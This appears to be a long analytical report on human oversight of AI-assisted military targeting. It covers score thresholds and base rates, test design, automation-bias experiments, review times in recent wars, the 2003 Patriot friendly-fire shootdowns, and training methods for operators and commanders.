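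If the software's probabilities are accurate, 39 of every 100 objects that it rates at 61% are harmless. A lookout who has only that number to go on and confirms every object will be wrong about those 39. His confirmation is useful only if he knows something that the software doesn't, so a tester should find out whether he had any other information before calling this human error and sending him on a course.

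The tester should also check objects that score above the line. Of every 100 objects scored at 71%, 29 are harmless, and the system engages all 100 without asking anyone. An investigation into human error would miss those 29 because no lookout made a mistake. Whoever set the line at 70% accepted these errors in advance. Accepting them may be defensible against missiles that leave no time for questions, but much less so against slow vehicles at a checkpoint.

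The percentages themselves depend on where the base is. Suppose engineers tuned the software at a base where half of all approaching objects were threats, and the army then moves it to a quieter one where only one in ten is. If threats and harmless objects look the same as before, the odds of a threat at any given score are now a ninth of what they were:

61%: odds of 0.61 ÷ 0.39 = 1.56, divided by 9 = 0.17, which is a probability of 15%

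70%: odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33, divided by 9 = 0.26, which is a probability of 21%

About four in five objects just above the automatic line would now be harmless, even though the software, the screen and the lookout are the same as at the first base. This is a good argument for Cummings's insistence on a context of use, and for retesting whenever the context changes.

#### From the story to a test plan

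The team turns the story into a test by filling in its details and then changing them one at a time. Suppose the story is set at dusk, four hours into the lookout's watch. His screen shows one request, with the score beside a camera image, and he has twenty seconds to answer. If he doesn't answer, the system holds fire. He has no one to consult.

| Detail | In the story | Changed to | What the team learns |
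|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | 61% | 30%, or no score | Whether he judges the image or follows the number |
| Time to answer | 20 seconds | 10 or 60 seconds | Whether more time would have prevented the mistake |
| Requests at once | 1 | 3 or 6 | How many he can handle |
| Light | Dusk | Day or night | Where the camera stops being useful |
| Time on watch | 4 hours | Just started, or 8 hours | When to relieve him |
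| If he doesn't answer | Hold fire | Fire, or ask another lookout | What the default does when he is overloaded |
| Second opinion | None | Another lookout, or another sensor | Whether independent information helps |

In the first row, the image must stay the same while the software's number changes. A lookout who confirms an object at 61% but refuses the same object at 30% is mostly following the software. Every version must also include both real threats and harmless objects. Otherwise, a lookout who refuses everything would get full marks, even though he would fail to stop a real attack.

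Changing one detail at a time gives 15 versions, the original plus two for each of seven details. With twenty objects in each version and a minute per object, one lookout needs five hours. Testing every combination would take 2,187 versions and 729 hours.

Changing one detail at a time saves work, but it cannot reveal failures that occur only when details are combined. A lookout may manage with ten seconds, and with three requests, but fail when he has three requests and ten seconds for each. Statisticians have designs that cover such pairs in few versions. For seven details with three settings each, 18 well-chosen versions are enough for every pair of settings to occur together. If lookouts do badly in one version, the team has to run more tests to find out which pair was responsible.

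The team should also vary what happens around the confirmation. The lookout might confirm, see a child in the image three seconds later and try to take it back. Or the score might flicker as the object moves, from 61% to 72% and down again. If the system fires while the score is at 72%, it has engaged an object that a person was still examining. The team can use model checking to look for this fault before anyone sits at the console, but only if someone has written the rule that the system must not fire while a request is open. That rule could be fatal if the object is a missile and the lookout is slow, so a commander has to decide whether to adopt it.

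Once the results are in, the team can write the certificate. It might allow the system to be used at this base by day, with no more than two requests open at a time, and require a second lookout at dusk. If lookouts using the camera image do no better than the software alone, the team can't count their confirmation as a safeguard. It then has to give them better information or have the base commander decide whether he would let the system fire at 61% without them.

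## How well do people supervise automated targeting?

The lookout who confirms a harmless object at 61% may have trusted the software too much, or he may have had no better information. Since 2022, researchers have run several experiments in which people in roughly his position must identify or attack a target with advice from a machine. The results differ widely. In one study, people abandoned their own judgement about two times in three when a robot's advice contradicted it. In another, the machine's labels made no measurable difference.

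### Nine thousand people and an aeroplane

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports by far the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

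The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right only half the time, it must have contradicted them in about half of the rounds, so they switched in up to 46% of disagreements. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least general knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

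The curve shows how often people switched their answers, but it doesn't separate those who corrected a mistake on good advice from those who dropped a right answer on bad advice. The experts at the far end may have been better judges of the advice, or just more stubborn. There were also few of them, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### Random advice about whom to kill

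In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) raised the imagined stakes by telling participants that they were choosing targets for a drone and reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol. Participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

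| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or hold when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than random guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a plain machine with a text box. Those who changed their answers had been less confident in their first answer than those who didn't. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

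Deferring would have been the right policy if the robot had been more accurate than the participants, and they assumed it was. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Twelve trials gave them little chance to find out otherwise. The random robot disagreed with the laboratory group in about six trials, and a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed in about four. The experiments therefore show that people assume an untested machine is competent, but not that they would keep trusting a machine they had seen fail.

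Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't model how armed forces identify targets. In particular, participants couldn't check what the robot said, because the symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke and they had only a shaky memory of it.

### Cadets and soldiers

Officer cadets did better than civilians in a version of the aeroplane task. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted,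 the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education, including practice with AI, may explain the gap, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in practice. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has little reason to refuse advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and much happened in AI in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

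Kahn and colleagues also report how often both groups rejected *correct* advice, but their figure of about 45% of trials is probably far too high. If it were right, this error would be much more common than following bad advice. There should be about 524 trials with AI advice, since 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and four of the nine conditions included AI advice. The analysis has 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

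In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether image-recognition labels affect decisions to shoot. They asked 81 Australian cadets to act as the gunner of a remote weapon that protects a patrol. In each video of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some videos had boxes and labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software. The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether they were right or wrong. The object mattered more than the labels did. In one set of videos, cadets made more wrong decisions when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle.

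These cadets knew the labels could be wrong, and they could see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

The experiments closest to real targeting are Israeli. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a reconstruction of a decision-support system that an army uses for targeting, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

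This is good evidence that soldiers don't trust a recommendation more just because a computer made it. It is much weaker evidence that they supervise computers well, because the comparison is between sources of advice, not between right and wrong advice. Suppose participants approved 80% of the strikes an officer recommended and 70% of those the software recommended. They would be averse to the software but might still approve far too many of its strikes.

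Senior officers also express caution about AI in surveys. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. But the survey concerned strategic decisions, and officers' answers about trust may not predict what they would approve during an operation.

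### Why supervision fails

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because people deferred most when they had no evidence of their own, as in the drone experiments, and least when they could see the rifle. This suggests that an army should worry more about reviewers who see only a score and a location than about gunners who look through a good camera.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is following a wrong recommendation, and an *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The aeroplane and drone experiments could detect only errors of commission. In the valley, however, the software may label a launcher correctly and show nothing about the school beside it. An operator who relies on the software to point out whatever matters will then approve the attack, even though everything the software showed was correct.

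Some people defer to the machine because they never look at the contrary evidence, while others look at it and still believe the machine. A better display may help the first group but probably not the second. Deferring also spreads the blame for a bad outcome, which can make it attractive to people who must make many painful decisions. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral buffering".

People can also make the opposite error of rejecting correct information from a machine, which can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. A rule that always favours human judgement over the machine's output would not have prevented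 this.

#### Long watches and rare errors

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a watch lasts hours. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied long watches in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate changed little.

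People are even more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues at Harvard had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An officer whose software is nearly always right is in a similar position, because the errors he is looking for are rare.

People also become less vigilant when automation performs steadily. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to watch an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. People caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant.

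An invented example shows how this could affect targeting. Suppose one program makes 200 wrong proposals in every 1,000, and its wary supervisor catches 82% of them, so 36 get through. A better program makes only 50 wrong proposals in every 1,000, but its supervisor has relaxed and catches 33% of them, so about 34 get through. The better program makes a quarter as many errors, but almost as many get past the supervisor.

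#### Overload

A reviewer can fall behind even when he has enough time, on average, to review every target. Suppose an officer needs a minute on average to review a target, and a new one arrives every 75 seconds on average. He is busy only 80% of the time, but a queue still forms because targets arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. The standard formula for random arrivals and random review times gives an average wait of four minutes before he looks at a target. If the average gap between targets shrinks from 75 seconds to 63, the average wait grows to 20 minutes.

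When proposed targets arrive faster than a reviewer can check them, he can work faster and check each one less carefully, or let the queue grow and approve attacks based on outdated information. Software that proposes targets faster makes both more likely, unless somebody also adds reviewers.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

**Explanations** can help people catch an error, but they can also lead people to accept one. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made participants as willing to approve a strike recommended by the software as one recommended by a human officer. That greater acceptance is an improvement only if the software's advice was good. The abstract reports that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, but it doesn't claim that participants approved better strikes.

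Civilian research gives some reason to doubt that people supervise automated targeting well. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the designs that best reduce automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

Showing the evidence may therefore work better than showing an argument. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which it helped to rate candidates on several factors instead of giving each a single score. The equivalent for the brigade's operator would be three timestamped thermal images. A sentence saying that the vehicle's shape is "consistent with a launcher" would give her nothing to check.

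**Displayed confidence** has a similar problem. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and a real test record ought to influence people. But in this experiment the label raised acceptance even though the adviser described as well tested was wrong exactly as often as the untested one.

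Even accurate confidence scores may not help much. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues at IBM showed people an AI's confidence in each prediction it made about strangers' incomes. The scores led participants to rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their decisions more accurate. To improve their decisions, they would have needed, like the lookout, to know something that the AI didn't.

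**Enforced delays** have better support, though the best-known test concerned healthy meals. Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people either wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. Holbrook and colleagues report that these methods reduced overtrust, and suggest trying them on life-or-death decisions. But participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and a commander in a hurry would probably dislike them more.

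Making people decide first doesn't always stop them from deferring to the machine. Holbrook's participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them still changed it when the robot disagreed. A delay helps only if people have something to examine, and an officer who can see only a score has nothing more to check in an extra thirty seconds.

**A second reviewer** could be the safest remedy if the two people judge separately. If each misses one wrong target in five and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 25 gets past both. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the target and always agrees, one in five still gets through. In 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation made about as many automation errors as people working alone. To get the benefit of a second reviewer, an army should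 hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and, better still, give the second a different source of information.

Reminding people of their responsibility may be popular because it is easy. In the hiring experiment, stressing that the final decision was the user's didn't help. Improving the software can help more. BrainFacts also describes a study in which AI assistance raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of their remaining mistakes, so the researchers studied how the AI went wrong and adjusted it to mislead people less often.

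None of this evidence comes from people who reviewed real targets. So far, the most promising approach for an army seems to be giving reviewers independent evidence and enough time to use it. Both become harder to provide as the number of targets grows.

### How much time do reviewers have in a war?

#### Iran

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran in 2026. Most of the public information about how it did so comes from journalists. According to Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Kahn and colleagues, the command extensively used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes.

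The number of people who reviewed the targets and the time they spent aren't public. The following table is hypothetical and doesn't describe the actual operation. It assumes that all the reviewing for 1,000 strikes took place within the 24 hours, was spread evenly, and was the reviewers' only work. The time for each review is then the number of reviewers on duty × 1,440 minutes ÷ the number of reviews.

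| Reviewers on duty at any time | One review per target | Two separate reviews per target | Two reviews, and reviewers refuse half of 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours | 36 minutes |

A large number of strikes therefore doesn't prove that anybody rubber-stamped them. A hundred reviewers could have checked each target twice, for more than an hour each time. But armies adopt such software partly so that they need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. If twenty people had to cover the whole day in three shifts, fewer than seven would be on duty at a time, and each target would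 get about ten minutes of one person's attention on average. If half the targets came up within two hours, each of those would get less than two minutes.

The real reviews may have begun long before the war. An army can prepare a list of fixed targets, such as air bases, over months. Five reviewers working eight hours a day for 60 days can spend 2.4 hours on each of 1,000 targets. But a building that was a barracks in January may be full of displaced families by the time of the strike. If the reviews were done that early, the time spent on the final check matters most, and it is also unknown.

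#### Gaza

Journalists have reported how long officers spent reviewing targets in Gaza, but the figure is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, drawing on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, repeats two of the best-known claims, that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many officers approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days.

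The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) contested the account in a statement reproduced in Today in the Markets. They said that the "system" was a database analysts used to verify targets, and that their procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* adds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Both could be true even if an approval took 20 seconds, since a rule about who decides doesn't specify how long that person must think.

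Kahn and colleagues also consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the decisive human choices took place higher up, much as someone chose the 70% line for the lookout's base. The accepted level of civilian harm was another such choice, and reviewers could not have corrected it by examining each target more carefully. A former IDF legal adviser told a newspaper, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The same report cites Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, for a figure of about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. The IDF maintains that its assessments follow the law.

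To settle the matter, outsiders would need the logs, which could show the distribution of review times, how often officers refused a proposal and how many refusals their superiors overruled. The experiments can't replace the logs, because a soldier who tends to distrust software in a study might still approve its proposal in 20 seconds during a war, when he has hundreds of targets to review and a commander who wants more.

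#### Ukraine

Accounts from Ukraine give much more detail about the speed of targeting than about how people review targets. Kahn and colleagues list three systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield data and offer recommendations, and Ukraine's defence ministry says it has deployed Delta at all levels of its forces. Press reports in 2022 claimed that GIS Arta had reduced the time between spotting a target and firing at it from about twenty minutes to one. That minute would have to include sending the data and loading the gun as well as any human judgement about the target.

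A short review may be less worrying in Ukraine than in Gaza. An artillery officer who watches a tank through a drone's camera can recognise it in seconds, as the Australian cadets did with the rifle. Deciding from phone records and other data whether a man belongs to an armed group takes much longer, and the officer can't confirm the answer by looking at him. Public accounts don't show how many Ukrainian strikes are of each kind, or how often officers reject the software's recommendations.

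#### When every target is lawful

More and better reviewers would reduce mistakes, but not necessarily destruction. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and that armies have often held back simply because they couldn't find or process every target. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If each of those targets were lawful, a conscientious reviewer would have no legal ground to refuse any of them.

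One remedy they discuss is to presume that a software-assisted strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. "High-value" would be hard to define, and an enemy could exploit a fixed limit by moving soldiers among civilians.

It is also unclear how much of the destruction to blame on the software. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI decision support contributed to the exceptionally high civilian death toll in Gaza. Shereshevsky leaves open whether, without such systems, an army in such a hostile conflict would have destroyed much less or kept attacking as many targets as its people could find.

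## How are operators and commanders trained to keep control?

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot is an air-defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. About ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The two aircraft were among only eleven targets that American Patriot units engaged in that phase of the war.

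### What the Patriot crews had learned

The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They had completed their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

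The American account comes mostly from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the general who ran the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people and watching crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticised the training for its "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

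Hawley puts the time for the Tornado decision at less than ten seconds, far below the British figure. The difference matters for training because a crew with a minute can question the computer's label and call a neighbouring unit, while a crew with ten seconds can do little more than what they have already practised.

In the second shooting, a commander didn't know what his order would do. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that somebody could check the target again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, and its seeker found the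 F/A-18 instead.

The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

#### How much of it was training?

Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado. The British board also blamed the computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the routes planned for returning aircraft, and a fault in the Tornado's identification system that its crew couldn't see. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider air picture. A well-trained crew might have doubted the symbol on the screen, but they would have had few ways to check it.

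*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases to support the theory that military accidents stem from how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley's research partly fits this theory. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem and operator training never covered it. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army gave Patriot to crews with less experience and less training.

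The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators' training did not fit the war they fought in Iraq. They had learned to trust software that ran largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the enemy fired only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall, but wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

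#### What changed afterwards

The Army accepted that the Patriot system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added another layer of oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into the course and taught trainees how to query the computer's classification. The Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot engagements and still held it in 2017.

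These changes didn't clearly fix the problem. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. The test unit completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, and friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still too frequent. For fiscal year 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that the old errors returned when a test departed from its script.

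### What each role has to learn

Boardman and McNeish want everyone involved in deploying and using a system to be trained to make informed choices about it. Trainers could draw an examination question for each role from the Patriot cases.

| Role | What they must be able to do | A question from the Patriot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Recognise the system's limits and signs of failure, and intervene | What will the computer call a friendly jet that descends towards you without answering identification signals? |
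| Commander | Decide when to switch the system on, within what limits, and when to refuse it | Your launchers are on standby in automatic mode. What happens if you order them to "ready"? |
| Legal adviser | Check that the rules for firing still work when the machine is wrong | How many friendly flights would meet the criteria that allow the crew to fire in self-defence? |
| Maintainer | Know which faults remove control, and tell the operator about them | Which failures of the identification system show no warning in the cockpit? |

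Operators tend to worry most about not understanding the machine. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. On a scale from 1 to 8, "incomplete understanding of how the system works" had the highest average score, 6.9. Trouble keeping track of the situation came next, at 5.6. Automation bias scored only 3.0. Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the dangers of this bias so heavily that they wouldn't simply agree with the computer.

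That confidence may be misplaced, because an operator who doesn't understand the machine can't tell when to doubt it. More experienced soldiers in the study said operators could still rely on the system too much in less obvious ways. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching operators why the system does something, as well as which settings to change. For example, an operator who adjusts the radar should know what the adjustment will stop her from seeing.

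Commanders need enough arithmetic to estimate how often an alarm will be false. Suppose each of the 41,000 coalition flights passed a Patriot radar once, and the computer mistook one in 4,500 for a missile. That would produce about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles, so a missile symbol would be wrong half the time. A commander who understands this may allow automatic fire when he expects a missile attack and forbid it when hundreds of friendly aircraft are returning. Patriot's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all, but a commander who has never practised refusing automatic mode may not realise that he can.

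He also has to rehearse his limits with the people who will carry them out. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible limit, but it failed because the director's understanding of "ready" didn't match what the machine did in that state.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to have lawyers available to advise commanders, including on what to teach their troops. The crew that killed the Tornado's airmen had obeyed the rules of engagement, which the British board found too weak to prevent such a mistake. If a lawyer learns that permission to fire depends on the computer's label, they can ask how often the label is wrong and insist on a second sign of hostility before anyone fires.

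**Maintainers** seldom appear in debates about human control, though their work determines what an operator can find out. The Tornado's encrypted identification system passed a ground crew check before the flight, but the board thought a power failure had probably disabled it without triggering a warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. Technicians working on both the aircraft and the battery needed to know that their routine jobs affected the risk of friendly fire.

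### Methods of practice

#### Wrong advice on purpose

The Defense Science Board called for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". The simplest kind is a wrong recommendation from the system. An instructor picks an error that the system has made in tests, such as labelling a descending jet as a missile, and puts evidence against the label on the console so that the trainee doesn't have to guess. The instructor then mixes the error in with many correct recommendations, without warning, and afterwards shows the trainee where the evidence was.

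In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues in Berlin had 24 people operate a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had met a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than the others, though some still didn't check enough. Telling people about the danger of trusting a computer too much may also help a little. In a flight simulation with two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that lessons on automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed, but didn't help them notice problems when the computer had raised no alarm.

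Both results come from laboratories, and neither shows that the habit lasts until a war. Training could also teach people to reject every recommendation. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, want crews to avoid both blind faith and wholesale mistrust. Instructors should therefore include recommendations that look odd but are right, and count rejecting them as a mistake.

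Training should also keep varying the system errors that crews face. Hawley and Mares point out that the errors of 2003 were examples of a larger class, and the next war will bring different ones. A crew that has seen the Tornado scenario ten times will recognise that error, so it has to catch an unfamiliar kind of error to show that it has learned to question the system.

#### "What if?" on a quiet watch

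Long, uneventful hours can reduce vigilance, but crews can use some of them for practice. For example, the crew chief describes a friendly aircraft coming back early, from the wrong direction, with its identification system dead. One operator says what the screen would show, what she would check and whom she would call, while a colleague keeps watching the real screen. The crew then compares her answer with the procedure and notes anything the procedure doesn't cover. If nobody knows whom to call, they can find out before a real event.

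James Driskell and colleagues found in a 1994 review that this kind of mental rehearsal improved performance by about half a standard deviation on average, roughly two-thirds of the gain from actual practice. It helped more with thinking tasks than with physical ones. The benefit had shrunk by about half after two weeks, which suggests that rehearsals should be short and frequent. Most of the studies involved sport or laboratory tasks, and there seems to be no published trial with crews who supervise weapons. The exercise may also draw attention away from the radar, so a trial would need to measure what the crew misses during the discussion as well as what they gain from it.

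#### Training inside the real console

Patriot crews can practise on their own consoles with simulated targets, which is called embedded training. The crew switches the console to an exercise mode, and the software shows simulated tracks on the normal screens while the link to the launchers stays disconnected. Soldiers can train this way on deployment, with the same buttons and software version that they will use in combat.

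Deployment matters because vigilance is hard to teach anywhere else. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot crews typically work shifts of 12 to 24 hours in a war zone but rarely watch a screen for long at home. A two-hour simulator session can teach a crew to handle thirty tracks at once, but not to notice the only important track eleven hours into a shift.

Airport screening software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught each one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. That result supports giving crews a brief, busy exercise in the middle of a long watch.

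When airport screeners are tested with a fake threat image, the system can tell them it was fake before anyone opens the bag. A missile crew training with simulated tracks on a live display might fire at one, or dismiss a real track as part of the exercise. The exercise must therefore be unable to launch anything, and another crew has to monitor the real airspace while it runs. Embedded training thus requires extra people, even though the software costs little to run again.

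#### Training the machine with the crew

People who train together learn what to expect of each other, partly by trying each other's jobs. In 2013 Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah at MIT tried this with a robot. Each of their 36 participants worked with it on a simple assembly task, in which one partner placed screws and the other drilled. Some swapped roles with the robot during training, so that it could learn how they preferred to work, while others trained it by rewarding good actions. The pairs that had swapped roles were moving at the same time for 71% longer than the pairs that had used rewards, and the person waited 41% less.

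In a military version, the operator could first classify a set of radar tracks from the raw data without the software, then compare her answers with the software's. Where they differ, she and an instructor would work out which answer was right and what information was missing from the other. She would then supervise the software on new tracks and predict where it will make mistakes. If the software can adapt to her, engineers should record what it learned and test it again before it controls anything.

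An operator and a machine can work together smoothly without the operator being in control. They may waste less time because they can predict each other's actions or because the operator has stopped checking the machine, and the MIT measurements couldn't show which was true of a weapon crew. To find out, a trainer could make the machine behave wrongly after weeks of good cooperation and measure how long the operator takes to object.

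#### Reviewing what the machine did

Armies have long held after-action reviews, in which a unit discusses what it meant to do, what happened and why. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli estimated that such debriefings improve performance by about 25%. These reviews usually focus on people, so a unit with an AI system has to add some steps.

The crew first replays the event with the screens as they were, before anyone reveals how it ended. Each person says what they believed at the time of the event. An engineer then shows what the software had detected, which data it used and what it recommended. Next, the group looks for changes, such as an operator starting to skip a check or an engineer retraining the software on the week's flights. Finally, someone takes charge of each correction and reports back on it.

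Researchers at Oregon State University tried a similar procedure for judging an AI agent that played a strategy game. In 2022 Roli Khanna and colleagues reported that people who followed it were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault in the agent as people who assessed it in their own way. Although the participants knew such games and sat at a desk with time to think, the result supports asking structured questions about the machine instead of ending each exercise with a general chat.

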